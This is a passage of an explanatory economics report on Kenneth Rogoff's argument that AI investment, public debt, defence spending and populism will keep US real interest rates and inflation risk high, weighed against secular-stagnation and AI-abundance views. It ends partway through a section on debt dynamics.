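# Kenneth Rogoff on AI, inflation and the future of monetary policy

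## Why Rogoff expects interest rates and inflation risk to stay high

Kenneth Rogoff, an American economist at Harvard University, argues that the very low interest rates of the 2010s are unlikely to return and that the risk of inflation will stay high, even if artificial intelligence (AI) makes economies more productive. He says that AI investment competes with other borrowing for savings and resources, that faster growth does not repair public finances by itself, and that politicians will press central banks to tolerate inflation. Some economists disagree because they expect ageing populations to keep interest rates low for decades. Others expect AI to make goods and services so cheap that inflation fades.

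Rogoff is a grandmaster who gave up a chess career for economics. He joined Harvard in 1998 and was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund from 2001 to 2003, according to the career note published with Rogoff (2025), a video interview. His best-known book is *This Time Is Different* (2009), a history of financial crises written with Carmen Reinhart. They argued that slumps after financial crises are deeper and last far longer than ordinary recessions. In *Our Dollar, Your Problem* (2025), which is about the dollar's rise since the Second World War, Rogoff predicts another burst of US inflation within a decade.

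### How interest rates fit together

The nominal interest rate is the rate a borrower pays before adjusting for inflation. The real interest rate is the nominal rate minus expected inflation, so a 5% loan has a real rate of 2% when people expect prices to rise by 3% a year. The US Treasury sells inflation-indexed bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield is a fairly direct measure of the real rate, and subtracting it from the yield on an ordinary Treasury bond of the same length gives a rough measure of the inflation investors expect.

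The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, sets only a very short-term interest rate. Economists judge whether that rate is tight or loose by comparing it with the neutral rate, the real short-term rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. They can only estimate the neutral rate, and their estimates change. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* that many US estimates have risen by roughly 1 percentage point since 2020, after decades of decline.

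Investors set long-term rates. Someone with money to lend for ten years can buy a ten-year bond or make a series of short loans, and the two have to offer roughly comparable returns. That gives an approximate formula:

ten-year yield ≈ average real short-term rate expected over ten years + average inflation expected over ten years + term premium

The term premium is the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. A central bank that cuts its own rate lowers short-term rates for a while, but it may raise the term premium and the compensation investors want for inflation. In a 2026 Harvard Magazine interview, *‘Don’t Hold Your Breath’ for the Return of Low Interest Rates*, Rogoff said that long-term rates go up if investors think the Fed is cutting too far, because lenders want compensation for inflation and expect the Fed to have to reverse course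 sharply.

Claims about real interest rates, particular prices and overall inflation are easy to confuse. Real interest rates can rise while inflation stays at 2%. Some prices, such as those of electricity or computer chips, can rise while the general price level barely moves. Overall inflation can stay high while real rates are low or negative, as it did just after the pandemic.

### The forecast

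In the same interview, Rogoff said he expected borrowing costs to stay high because of very high public and private debt, demand for funds to finance AI, populist pressure to cut taxes and raise spending, the fragmentation of trade and geopolitics, and military budgets that have to grow after years of decline. He added that most of these affect large economies worldwide, not only the United States.

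Most of the items on this list affect real interest rates. A government borrowing for weapons and a company borrowing for a data centre draw on the same savings, so each must offer lenders more when the other borrows heavily. Fragmentation also raises some prices, because a firm cut off from its cheapest supplier pays more. None of this keeps overall inflation high for years unless the central bank allows it, so Rogoff bases his inflation forecast on other factors. Inflation had been above the Fed's 2% target for more than five years when he spoke. He expected the Iran war and the delayed effects of the 2025 tariff increases to keep it there for at least another one to two years, and he saw a "material risk" that it would last throughout the decade if people came to expect it. The Fed could in principle prevent that by holding rates high enough to restrain demand, but Rogoff doubted that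 this would be easy under political attack.

He has also made bolder forecasts. In remarks quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2025), he estimated that inflation in the Biden years ran a cumulative 10 to 12 percentage points above target and guessed that the next episode would bring 20 to 25. In June 2025, he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel of "10–20% inflation over a period". The two ranges barely overlap, which suggests that they are rough.

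He was less definite about interest rates. He told Harvard Magazine that very low rates "could come back" and that some of the factors that held them down are still at work. A major recession could bring rates down significantly, though probably not to the level of the 2010s. He also said that short-term rates were generally expected to drop slightly over the next couple of years, but so far they have risen. *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the Fed raised its rate in September 2026 and held it in October. By late November investors expected another increase in December.

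### Secular stagnation or debt supercycle

For more than a decade Rogoff has argued against secular stagnation, the thesis that ageing and weak investment keep growth and real interest rates low for decades. The American economist Alvin Hansen proposed it in 1938, during the Great Depression, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, revived it in 2013. In his 2015 lecture *Reflections on Secular Stagnation*, Summers called it "the profound macroeconomic challenge of the next 20 years" for the industrial world and put low real interest rates at the centre of his argument.

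In this reasoning, the real interest rate is the price that balances what people want to save against what firms want to invest. People who expect a long retirement save more, and a workforce that has stopped growing needs fewer new factories and offices, so the balancing rate falls, possibly below zero. The central bank may be unable to lower rates that far, because people switch to cash if nominal rates go far below zero. If inflation is 1% and the balancing real rate is minus 2%, for example, the lowest real rate the central bank can deliver is about minus 1%, and demand stays too low year after year. The proposed remedy is for governments to borrow and invest. DeLong (2017) recommended this in *Sluggish Future*, part of a published exchange with Rogoff, who, by DeLong's account, thought the low rates were temporary.

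In Rogoff's rival account, the debt supercycle, the low rates after 2008 were largely a long but temporary after-effect of a debt-fuelled financial crisis. Rogoff (2024) restated this account in *Debt Supercycle versus Secular Stagnation* for a conference of central bankers in Singapore. In his slides, he called the whole secular stagnation discussion "greatly overblown" and suggested that a single wave of debt trouble had started in the United States, moved to Europe and perhaps now reached China. Laura Alfaro (2024), who discussed the paper there, pointed out that economists had already had this argument about the 1930s. Hansen blamed a lack of investment demand, while Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the Fed, argued in 1983 that the banking collapse had made the Depression so long. On the crisis account, households that have lost wealth spend less, house prices take years to adjust, new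 regulation holds back bank lending, and politicians fight over who bears the losses. Rogoff told Patel that this last process alone can take five or ten years. When it ends, growth and interest rates pick up again.

Paul Krugman, in a response reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Thinking About Ken Rogoff*, pointed out that real interest rates were already low and falling during the credit boom before 2008, when by Rogoff's logic heavy borrowing should have held them up. The debt supercycle can therefore explain at most the extra fall after 2008, and the earlier decline must have another cause.

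Real interest rates have risen since 2021, as Rogoff predicted, but that doesn't settle why they rose. Economists in the Summers camp recommended large public deficits because deficits absorb savings and raise the interest rate that balances saving and investment. Governments have since run large deficits, so both theories would predict higher real rates.

### Seven centuries of real rates

To show that interest rates in the 2010s were unusual, Rogoff needed a longer record than the few decades most studies use. In *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311–2022* (2024), Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing built one from the rates on long-term government borrowing in eight countries: Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Britain, the United States and Japan. They subtracted expected inflation from the nominal rates and combined the results into a global series, weighted by the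 size of each economy.

They then asked what kind of series it is. In a random walk, each year's rate is last year's rate plus a shock, and the shock never wears off:

r(t) = r(t−1) + shock

In a trend-stationary series, the rate moves around a straight line and shocks fade:

r(t) = a + b·t + u(t), where u(t) tends back to zero

The choice matters a good deal for the 2010s, because a fall in real rates after a financial crisis may be permanent if rates follow a random walk but should reverse if they are trend-stationary. Rogoff and his co-authors found that rates are trend-stationary, and in the working-paper version they described the return to trend as moderately rapid. *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), puts the slope *b* at about minus 1.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year.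 That comes to 1.6 percentage points a century, or 0.16 a decade.

Real interest rates in the 2010s look like a temporary departure from such a gradual trend. Rogoff estimates that the ten-year inflation-indexed yield averaged about zero from 2012 to 2021, and that it touched minus 1% after the pandemic. Writing for the research site VoxEU, he and his co-authors concluded that the fall after 2008 was probably due more to cyclical factors than to lasting ones. They also tested for dates when the behaviour of the series changed permanently, and consistently found breaks at the Black Death and the European sovereign defaults of 1557, but not at 2008. They did not find population or productivity to be a convincing driver of real rates over long periods, which counts against the usual explanation of secular stagnation.

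The result depends heavily on data from the distant past. The NBER summary notes that the downward trend does not appear in the last 150 years of data alone, where real rates look much more like a random walk. Anyone who doubts that loans to medieval city-states are relevant to modern bond markets has to rely on this shorter record, which leaves open the possibility that the fall in rates in the 2010s was permanent.

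Even taken at face value, the trend is of little use for forecasting the next ten years. A drift of 0.16 points is tiny beside the swings of several points that real rates have made within single decades. The trend also slopes down, which is in tension with a forecast of rising rates. Rogoff had good reason to expect an increase through mean reversion when the real yield was zero. Once the yield is back on its trend line, mean reversion implies no further increase, and if the yield overshoots, it implies a fall. Any forecast of even higher rates therefore has to rest on debt, defence and AI, and the seven-century series does not measure how strong those forces are.

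Rogoff's co-author Paul Schmelzing has interpreted such data differently. In an earlier essay, which the economist Dirk Niepelt quotes on his website, Schmelzing treated the fall in rates in recent decades as part of a much longer "millennial trend", which suggests that the fall is not temporary. Like Rogoff, he doubted that secular stagnation could fully explain it. In a companion study of short-term rates, *Rethinking Short-Term Real Interest Rates and Term Spreads Using Very Long-Run Data*, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) urged caution about the idea that Covid marked a break and stressed continuity. They also found that the gap between long-term and short-term rates has been widening over the centuries, so long-term rates could stay up even if the neutral rate does not.

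### Jackson Hole, August 2026

On 28 August 2026 Rogoff gave the luncheon address at the Kansas City Fed's annual symposium for central bankers and academics in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford University, described his subject as the end of low real interest rates and what it means for the US budget.

Ehsan (2026) reports in *A Harvard Economist Says the Debt Reckoning Is Coming* that Rogoff complained on CNBC of an academic consensus of "low forever" and named AI investment, geopolitical tension and populism among the forces raising yields. He also predicted "some kind of debt crisis, financial repression, inflation, maybe something more dramatic". Financial repression means rules and pressure that make banks, insurers and pension funds hold government debt at low yields. In the Chinese report *哈佛经济学家Rogoff：美国需要一场“危机冲击”才能解决债务问题*, 杨 writes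 that Rogoff called the Iran war a small shock compared with what the next five years could bring, such as cyberwar or disruption from AI.

Rogoff's most testable prediction, reported in 财联社's *前IMF首席经济学家：沃什为9月加息打开大门* (2026), another Chinese news report, was that the ten-year Treasury yield would be higher in a year. He again called the rise in real yields a return to normal and attributed the earlier lows to the after-effects of 2008 and the pandemic. He listed demographic change among the long-run forces pushing rates up, whereas Summers says it pushes them down. Ageing can lower rates because people save as they approach retirement, but it can also raise them because retirees spend their savings and draw public pensions.

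Rogoff also recorded a conversation with the economist Steven Davis that day, the Hoover Institution's *Real Interest Rates And Fiscal Prudence* (2026). He said he had been right about secular stagnation and real interest rates. The two discussed how incentives within the economics profession had led prominent economists to give imprudent advice on public borrowing, and how poorly economists understand real interest rates. That poor understanding is in some tension with his column from the same week, *Is the Trump Treasury panicking?* (Rogoff, 2026), in which he described the rise in long-term rates as something he had "long argued was inevitable".

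### Yields and inflation in December 2026

In June 2025 Rogoff told Patel what US yields were at the time and said they were "going to drift up", which they have. The table compares his figures with those Ehsan gave for the week of Jackson Hole and with the closing yields on 3 December 2026, reported in *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026) by the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经).

| US Treasury yield | June 2025 | Late August 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
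|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | about 4.5% | near 4.7% | 5.07% |
| 10-year, inflation-indexed | a little over 2% | – | 2.93% |
| 30-year | about 5% | above 5.2% | 5.42% |
| 30-year, inflation-indexed | – | near 3% | 3.31% |

A weak jobs report the next day brought the ten-year yield down only to 5.04% and the thirty-year to 5.39%, according to *บอนด์ยีลด์ร่วง หลังสหรัฐเผยจ้างงานวูบในเดือนพ.ย* (2026), a report by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์.

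Yields on inflation-indexed bonds are evidence for Rogoff's view of real interest rates and against his view of inflation. The real ten-year yield has risen by most of a percentage point, more than the nominal yield has. The gap between them, a rough measure of expected inflation, has shrunk from a little under 2.5 points to about 2.1. Investors are demanding much higher real rates but are not betting on a decade of high inflation. Rogoff's explanation in June 2025, which may be right, was that investors put too much faith in the Fed's independence.

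The Fed's current campaign against inflation is a weak explanation for even part of the rise in real yields. The two-year indexed yield is 2.81%. Together with the ten-year figure, that implies an average real yield of about 3% for the eight years after the first two, so investors do not expect real rates to fall back once the campaign ends. The yields alone do not show how much of that 3% is term premium and how much reflects a higher neutral rate. Europe suggests that the difference matters. Angeloni (2026) writes in *Three Lessons from Jackson Hole for Governments and Central Banks* that long-term rates around the world have reached or passed their levels before the financial crisis, yet the European Central Bank recently reaffirmed its estimate that the euro area's real neutral rate is zero. Angeloni expects that estimate to rise.

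US inflation is well above the Fed's 2% target. Consumer prices in October 2026 were 3.8% higher than a year earlier on the Fed's preferred index, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). The core rate, which leaves out food and energy, was 3.3%, the highest in three years. The better-known consumer price index has no twelve-month rate for October because a government shutdown stopped price collection in October 2025. Its September rate was 3.7%, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026) reports that this index rose 22.0% in five years, which is about 4% a year. Inflation of 2% a year would have raised it by a little over 10%.

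These numbers fit Rogoff's forecast but don't confirm the theory behind it. Rogoff himself says that the closing of the Strait of Hormuz in the Iran war cut off perhaps 20% of the world's oil supply, raised inflation significantly and pushed up long-term rates, and that the war itself may cost close to a trillion dollars. Fuel drove the jump in consumer prices in September, and tariffs have made imports more expensive. All of this would have raised yields and inflation even without an AI boom or high public debt. The core rate is better evidence than the headline rate because it excludes petrol, but it still reflects tariffs on goods and the fuel costs that airlines and hauliers pass on. Xinhua reports that Fed officials disagree about how to interpret it. Some regard the tariffs and supply shocks as temporary, while others fear that the effects have begun to spread and could become embedded,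 the condition under which Rogoff expected inflation to last through the decade.

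## Whether AI raises or lowers inflation and interest rates

Rogoff argues that AI raises interest rates because companies building data centres compete for savings, electricity, land and metals now, while most of the productivity gains come later. The opposing view is that the gains will be large enough, and come soon enough, to bring inflation down and let central banks cut rates.

### Investment now, productivity later

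In June 2025 Patel asked Rogoff to suppose that within 20 years AI could do any job that people do purely on computers. Rogoff answered that AI pushes real interest rates up "for lots of crude reasons", starting with its huge energy needs. He also said that investment has traditionally raised wages, but AI that replaces workers could make capital more valuable. Firms would then "just invest even more". He called AI only one of the forces pushing real rates up.

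Patel suggested another reason why rates might rise: people who expect to be richer may want to spend more today. A standard formula in growth theory describes this effect:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth of consumption)

If impatience is 1%, the dislike of uneven consumption is 1 and people expect their consumption to grow by 1.5% a year, the real rate is 2.5%. If AI leads them to expect growth of 2.5%, the real rate rises to 3.5%. People who expect higher incomes save less, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. The expectation raises the rate even if the growth never arrives.

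According to estimates quoted in Silicon Continent's *r without g*, ageing, inequality and slow growth also increased the amount of assets people wanted to hold by 415% of GDP, while the supply rose by only 31%. Asset prices therefore rose and real interest rates fell. AI could reverse this by adding to the supply, because expected profits make companies more valuable and data centres and chips need financing.

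Technology companies now issue bonds to pay for some of this building, and these bonds compete with government debt for buyers. The Policy Center for the New South's *Benign or Malign?* (2026) lists this competition as a possible cause of higher Treasury yields. The introduction to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* attributes the climb in yields towards pre-2008 levels to the size of AI financing, but it leaves out the government's own borrowing. However, counting only bonds understates AI's demand for savings, because a company that builds a data centre out of its profits uses money its shareholders could have lent to someone else.

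### How a higher neutral rate can become inflation

Suppose the central bank's policy rate is 3.5% and people expect inflation of 3%, so the real rate is 0.5%. If the neutral rate is also 0.5%, policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Now an investment boom lifts the neutral rate to 1.5%, but the central bank does not notice and keeps its policy rate at 3.5%. Policy is now one percentage point too loose. Firms and households borrow and spend more than the economy can produce, employers compete for workers, and prices rise faster. If people then come to expect inflation of 3.5%, the real rate falls to zero and policy becomes even looser.

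In *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (2026), Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of St. Louis and Dallas, model an economy in which firms have to train workers and reorganise production before a new technology pays off. Measured productivity falls at first, because firms divert resources from producing goods, and rises later. Spending on the technology adds to demand immediately, so inflation rises before productivity does, which is the sequence Rogoff's argument requires.

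They then compared the Fed's usual response, estimated from past data, with a much tougher policy against inflation. The tougher policy reduced the short-run boom in output and working hours but hardly slowed adoption of the technology. This was true whether the technology made firms more productive in general or replaced labour. If the model is right, a central bank can prevent the inflation without giving up much of the later gain. An AI boom would then lead to lasting inflation only if the central bank chose not to act or misjudged the neutral rate.

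Their evidence from bank loans is weaker. Since early 2023, credit commitments for investment have grown about 6% more for firms in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank, even though the interest rates on their loans rose by 0.4 percentage points more. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan take this as a sign that such investment can stay strong when borrowing becomes expensive. But a surge in these firms' demand for loans would raise both the amount they borrow and the rate they pay, even if they were quite sensitive to interest rates.

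### Land, minerals and the price level

On 12 November 2026 Rogoff joined a panel at the Bank of Korea in Seoul, after lecturing there on secular stagnation. *Korea's AI windfall comes with risks* (Im, 2026) reports his warning that AI would put pressure on living costs and on the prices of land and minerals. "There are many resources which AI will devour," he said. His warning is mostly about particular prices.

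In *로고프 "AI 열풍 붕괴 100% 확신, 한국도 타격"* (배, 2026), Rogoff responded to Elon Musk and others who predict an age of abundance. He said that property in Seoul and mineral resources will never be plentiful, however far AI advances, and that the economy always creates new things to buy. He concluded that the pressure towards high prices would not disappear.

His examples show that some things will stay scarce. They do not show that overall inflation will be high. Suppose AI makes 30% of what households buy cheaper by 5% a year, while the tenth that depends most on land and minerals becomes 10% dearer. Everything else rises by 2%:

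inflation = 0.3 × (−5%) + 0.1 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 0.7%

A family looking for a flat would feel poorer, but inflation would be well below the Fed's target. The Fed could cut rates and stimulate demand until the remaining 60% of prices rose by a little over 4% a year, which would bring overall inflation to 2%. Rogoff described this kind of response to Patel in 2025, saying that deflation isn't automatic when some goods become cheaper because policymakers can raise demand enough to push up other prices. By the same reasoning, more expensive land and copper don't automatically produce inflation.

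Higher prices in one industry can still spread. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, warned in October 2026 of a "spillover" from AI price spikes into unrelated parts of the economy, as Hoffman and Goswami (2026) report in *AI is an inflation problem, Fed’s Goolsbee says*. Companies building data centres compete with housing developers and hospitals for electricians and transformers, and the developers and hospitals may pass the higher cost on to their customers. How long this lasts matters more than how many prices it reaches. If electricity makes up 2.5% of household spending and its price jumps by 20%, inflation is half a point higher for a year. The jump then drops out of the annual rate and inflation falls back, unless workers have won higher wages to compensate or people have come to expect further price rises.

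### Warsh and the Greenspan precedent

Before he became chair of the Fed, Kevin Warsh argued that AI expands what the economy can produce, lowers costs and therefore leaves room for lower interest rates. While Warsh was still President Trump's nominee, the Manhattan Institute, the think tank that employs Allison Schrager, published an article describing his hope that AI-driven growth could justify a rate cut.

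The argument is stronger than it may sound. Much of what firms sell consists of labour, so inflation depends heavily on labour costs per unit of output:

growth of unit labour costs ≈ wage growth − productivity growth

If wages grow by 4% a year and productivity by 2%, unit labour costs rise by 2%. If AI lifts productivity growth to 3%, they rise by only 1%, and workers can have the same pay rises with less inflation. A central bank that mistook the faster growth for overheating and raised rates would put people out of work unnecessarily. Leaving rates unchanged could also be a mistake. With a policy rate of 3.5%, a fall in expected inflation from 3% to 2% raises the real rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the central bank has to cut its rate by one percentage point to keep the real rate at 0.5%.

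The precedent is the late 1990s, when Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Fed, suspected that computers were raising productivity faster than official figures showed. He resisted colleagues who wanted to raise rates as unemployment fell. Unemployment went from about 5.5% in 1996 to about 4% in 2000, and inflation excluding food and energy barely moved.

But Greenspan mostly held rates steady, and they were not low. From 1996 to 2000 the Fed's policy rate stayed between 4.75% and 6.5%, which left a real rate of around 3% or more. The yield on ten-year inflation-indexed Treasury bonds was above 4% in early 2000. Investors wanted to finance the internet, and households whose shares had soared saw less reason to save. The 1990s therefore support Warsh's view of inflation and Rogoff's view of real interest rates.

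Whether the central bank can cut rates depends on which effect is larger. When inflation is on target, the neutral policy rate is roughly the neutral real rate plus expected inflation. In the example, that is 0.5% plus 3%, or 3.5%. If AI lowers expected inflation to 2% and does nothing else, the neutral policy rate falls to 2.5%, as Warsh hoped. If AI also raises the neutral real rate to 1.5%, the policy rate should stay at 3.5%. If the investment comes years before the productivity gains, the policy rate should first go up.

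Rogoff accepts much of the case that AI will lower inflation. He told Patel that productivity growth makes it easier for the Fed to deliver low inflation and good growth, and eases some of the pressure on it to inflate. He was not much worried about deflation, because he expected real rates to be high. If the neutral real rate is 3% and prices fall by 1% a year, the central bank needs a nominal rate of 2%, which it can easily set. With a neutral real rate of zero, it would need minus 1%, roughly the problem central banks faced in the 2010s.

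Rogoff (2018) took a similar position in *Economists vs. Scientists on Long-Term Growth*, calling a significant pickup in productivity growth within five years "quite plausible". In the column, reprinted in the Liberian newspaper The New Dawn, he said that faster growth would raise real rates and that central bankers could at best ride the wave as Greenspan had, though with more inflation this time. There is reason to expect more inflation, since Greenspan had cheap imports, a strong dollar and, by 1998, a federal budget surplus, while Warsh has tariffs and a large deficit.

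### The evidence so far

Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was $200 billion in 2024 and may approach $1 trillion by 2027, according to projections in the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). Total US private investment, about $5.5 trillion a year, has nevertheless stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018 because housing investment and, to a lesser extent, other construction have shrunk as a share. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, considers the net effect on the economy close to zero for now.

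His colleague Cristina Arellano gives another reason to expect a modest effect. The technology sector produces about 15% of US output but accounts for only 7% of consumption, and in the standard formula the neutral rate rises with consumption growth. She still thinks AI pushes up the neutral rate, and possibly prices, in the short and medium run.

Flat total investment is weaker evidence against Rogoff than it appears. If the supply of savings hardly responds to interest rates, an AI boom cannot increase total investment by much. Instead, competition for savings pushes up interest rates until enough house builders and home buyers drop out. But the Fed's efforts to reduce inflation also depress housing, so the figures don't show how much of the housing decline AI caused.

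There is little sign yet of the productivity boom that Warsh's argument depends on. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, and in the late 1990s it was closer to 3% a year. Even a high figure would need careful interpretation. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* explains that output per hour also rises when firms shed surplus working hours after a downturn, without any new technology.

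The gains from AI may just be delayed. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that tasks AI cannot yet do act as weak links in a chain. If AI instantly completes half the work on a project and people need as long as before for the rest, the project takes half the time, however good the AI is. Growth rises greatly only once AI has taken over the great majority of these weak links. Unremarkable productivity figures in 2026 fit this account, but they would look much the same if the gains were never going to be large.

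Bond prices offer some evidence about what investors expect. Stephen Miran, a former head of President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in the *Financial Times* in August 2026 that real yields had risen without a marked increase in the term premium or in expected inflation. According to the Policy Center for the New South's summary of his article, he attributed the rise almost entirely to investors expecting faster growth and therefore higher short-term rates in the long run. His breakdown of the yield is uncertain because economists estimate the term premium with models that often give different results. If he is right, investors expect higher real rates, as Rogoff does, but for a more optimistic reason.

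Those investors' inflation expectations give little support to Rogoff or Warsh. The gap between ordinary and indexed yields is close to the Fed's target, so they do not seem to expect AI to push inflation far below 2% either. But they may well expect AI to have large effects on prices and trust the Fed to offset them.

### If the boom ends in a crash

In Seoul, Rogoff said he was "100%" certain that the investment boom would end in a huge collapse, though he did not know when, 배 reports. He called South Korea, whose chip exports have soared, "almost like a suburb of Silicon Valley", and warned that the crash would be very painful there. In *Academic Papers*, Rogoff lists his August 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay as *The AI Growth Paradox: Why High Productivity Could Still Lead to a Crash*. A technology can succeed while the people who financed it lose their money, as many investors in railways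 and internet companies did.

Other economists are less sure. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation with the economists Jason Furman and Jared Bernstein, Krugman (2026) said he was surprisingly uncertain whether AI is a bubble. Bernstein called it "probably a bubble" but thought AI was likely to raise productivity significantly. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, doubts that AI spending alone kept the United States out of recession, but considers that spending fragile.

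A crash would probably lower both interest rates and inflation at first. Companies would cancel data centres and stop competing for savings, electricity and copper. Households would spend less because their shares had lost value. The Fed would cut rates, and frightened investors would buy Treasury bonds. After the internet bubble burst, the Fed lowered its policy rate from 6.5% at the end of 2000 to 1% in 2003, and the ten-year inflation-indexed yield fell from above 4% to about 2%.

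This does not contradict Rogoff's long-run forecast. He allows for lower rates in a major recession, and the indexed yield of about 2% in 2003 was still well above its level in the 2010s. His forecast also relies on debt and military spending, which would continue after a crash. But AI investment would no longer help hold rates up, at least for some years, so his forecast would depend more on those other forces. The timing matters most for his Jackson Hole prediction that the ten-year Treasury yield would be higher in a year. A crash before August 2027 could easily prove that wrong, even if he is right about the decade.

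## Whether AI-driven growth will relieve government debt

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects AI-led growth to bring in enough tax revenue to cut the federal deficit from about 6% of GDP to 3%. Rogoff accepts that this could happen but considers it probably wishful thinking. The disagreement matters for Rogoff's inflation forecast because a government that can grow out of its debt has less reason to inflate it away.

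### The case for growing out of the debt

Bessent promised two congressional committees a deficit with "a three in front of it" by the end of President Trump's term, according to Power 107's *Bessent backs 3% deficit goal despite 5% budget forecasts*. He told an audience in Dallas that 3% growth and an effort to contain spending would let the country "grow our way out of this", the news feed Live Terminal reports. The administration appears to expect 3% growth in significant part because of AI, according to Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). Its own budget still shows deficits above 5% of GDP through 2029.

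The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, is less hopeful. In February, CBO (2026) projected that the deficit would grow from 5.8% of GDP in 2026 to 6.7% in 2036, and that debt held by the public would rise from 101% to 120%. (The $40 trillion national debt that politicians quote is larger because it includes bonds held by the government's own trust funds.) Rising interest costs drive much of the increase. The primary deficit, which excludes interest, shrinks from 2.6% of GDP to 2.1%.

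CBO assumes AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. It expects the economy to grow by 1.8% a year, against the administration's 3.0%, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. An extra 0.1 points a year makes the economy about 1% larger after a decade, which raises tax revenue by less than 0.2% of GDP. If AI adds much more than that to growth, CBO's projections are too pessimistic.

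Optimists usually point to taxes. Bales (2026), in *The silent wager*, argues that a progressive tax system collects a rising share of income as people get richer, while spending depends mainly on the age of the population. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate both effects. They assume that AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point for 30 years, beyond what CBO already allows for. Debt then ends up lower by 39% of GDP, which offsets about half of the rise to 175% that CBO projects. Only 2 of those 39 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, partly because retirees' Social Security pensions rise with prices, while wages grow faster.

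### Who spends the gains

Rogoff doubts that politicians would let spending lag. In a 2026 column on AI and tax revenues, he wrote that rich countries could already have managed their finances better if their leaders had found it expedient. "Being rich has never been an obstacle to going bankrupt," he added. He told Patel that countries have often got into trouble even when their growth rate was higher than their interest rate.

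The record mostly supports him. Dynan and colleagues point out that neither federal revenue nor non-defence spending outside the main benefit programmes has shown a trend relative to GDP for six decades. Congress has tended to spend more, or cut taxes, as the country has become richer. If it does so again, much of the 39-point improvement will disappear. The best counterexample is the late 1990s, when the budget went into surplus during the internet boom. But Congress had raised taxes and capped spending earlier in the decade, and it cut taxes soon after the surplus appeared.

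A repeat of that boom would raise a lot of revenue. Reason (2026) estimates that one extra point of annual productivity growth would raise revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and eventually by $834 billion a year, or 1.8% of GDP. AI might also make government cheaper to run, for example in health programmes, where administration accounts for a quarter of the cost (Fortune, 2026).

Rogoff also expects AI to add to government spending. Workers who lose their jobs will need support, and new weapons may force the United States to spend more on defence, while an ageing population already costs more each year. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036, which beats Bessent's target but comes well after his deadline. They then account for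 longer lives and the extra years of pensions, displaced workers, lower taxes on capital, higher interest rates and an AI arms race. Together these could erase more than half the improvement and leave a deficit above 4%.

### Taxing capital instead of labour

Rogoff also expects AI to shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who are harder to tax because they have political power and can move their wealth. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab estimate that such a shift would roughly halve the extra revenue from rapid AI growth by 2030, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*. The gain would then be $216 billion, a tenth of that year's projected deficit, as Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports. Even without the shift, it would cover only about a fifth of the deficit. But in Yale's most optimistic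 scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, debt eventually levels off as a share of the economy, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026).

Dynan and colleagues find a similar penalty over 30 years. If AI adds a percentage point to productivity growth and the richest fifth of households receive all the gains as a mix of wages and capital income, debt ends up lower than CBO projects by 94% of GDP. If the gains are all capital income, debt is lower by only 49% of GDP, because the assumed tax rate is 15% instead of 25.9%.

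That 15% depends on the kind of capital income AI creates. They assume that half of it is the ordinary return on new equipment and buildings, which is taxed at only about 10%. The rest comes from existing assets and from unusually high profits, on which companies and shareholders together pay about 28%. Allowing for tax evasion brings the average down to 15%. If a few AI companies made enormous profits, the average would be closer to 28% and Rogoff's objection would be much weaker, unless those companies could move their profits abroad.

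Labour's share of US income was falling long before the current AI boom. Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* that it has declined particularly since 2000. Federal revenue has not fallen with it as a share of GDP. CBO expects 17.5% in 2026, slightly above the 50-year average of 17.3%, although new tariffs contribute to that figure. A gradual decline in labour's share therefore need not reduce revenue relative to GDP, but a sudden collapse might.

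### When interest rates rise with growth

Faster growth makes existing debt smaller relative to the economy, while interest makes the debt larger. The yearly change in the ratio of debt to GDP is roughly:

change in debt ratio ≈ (real interest rate − real growth rate) × debt ratio + primary deficit

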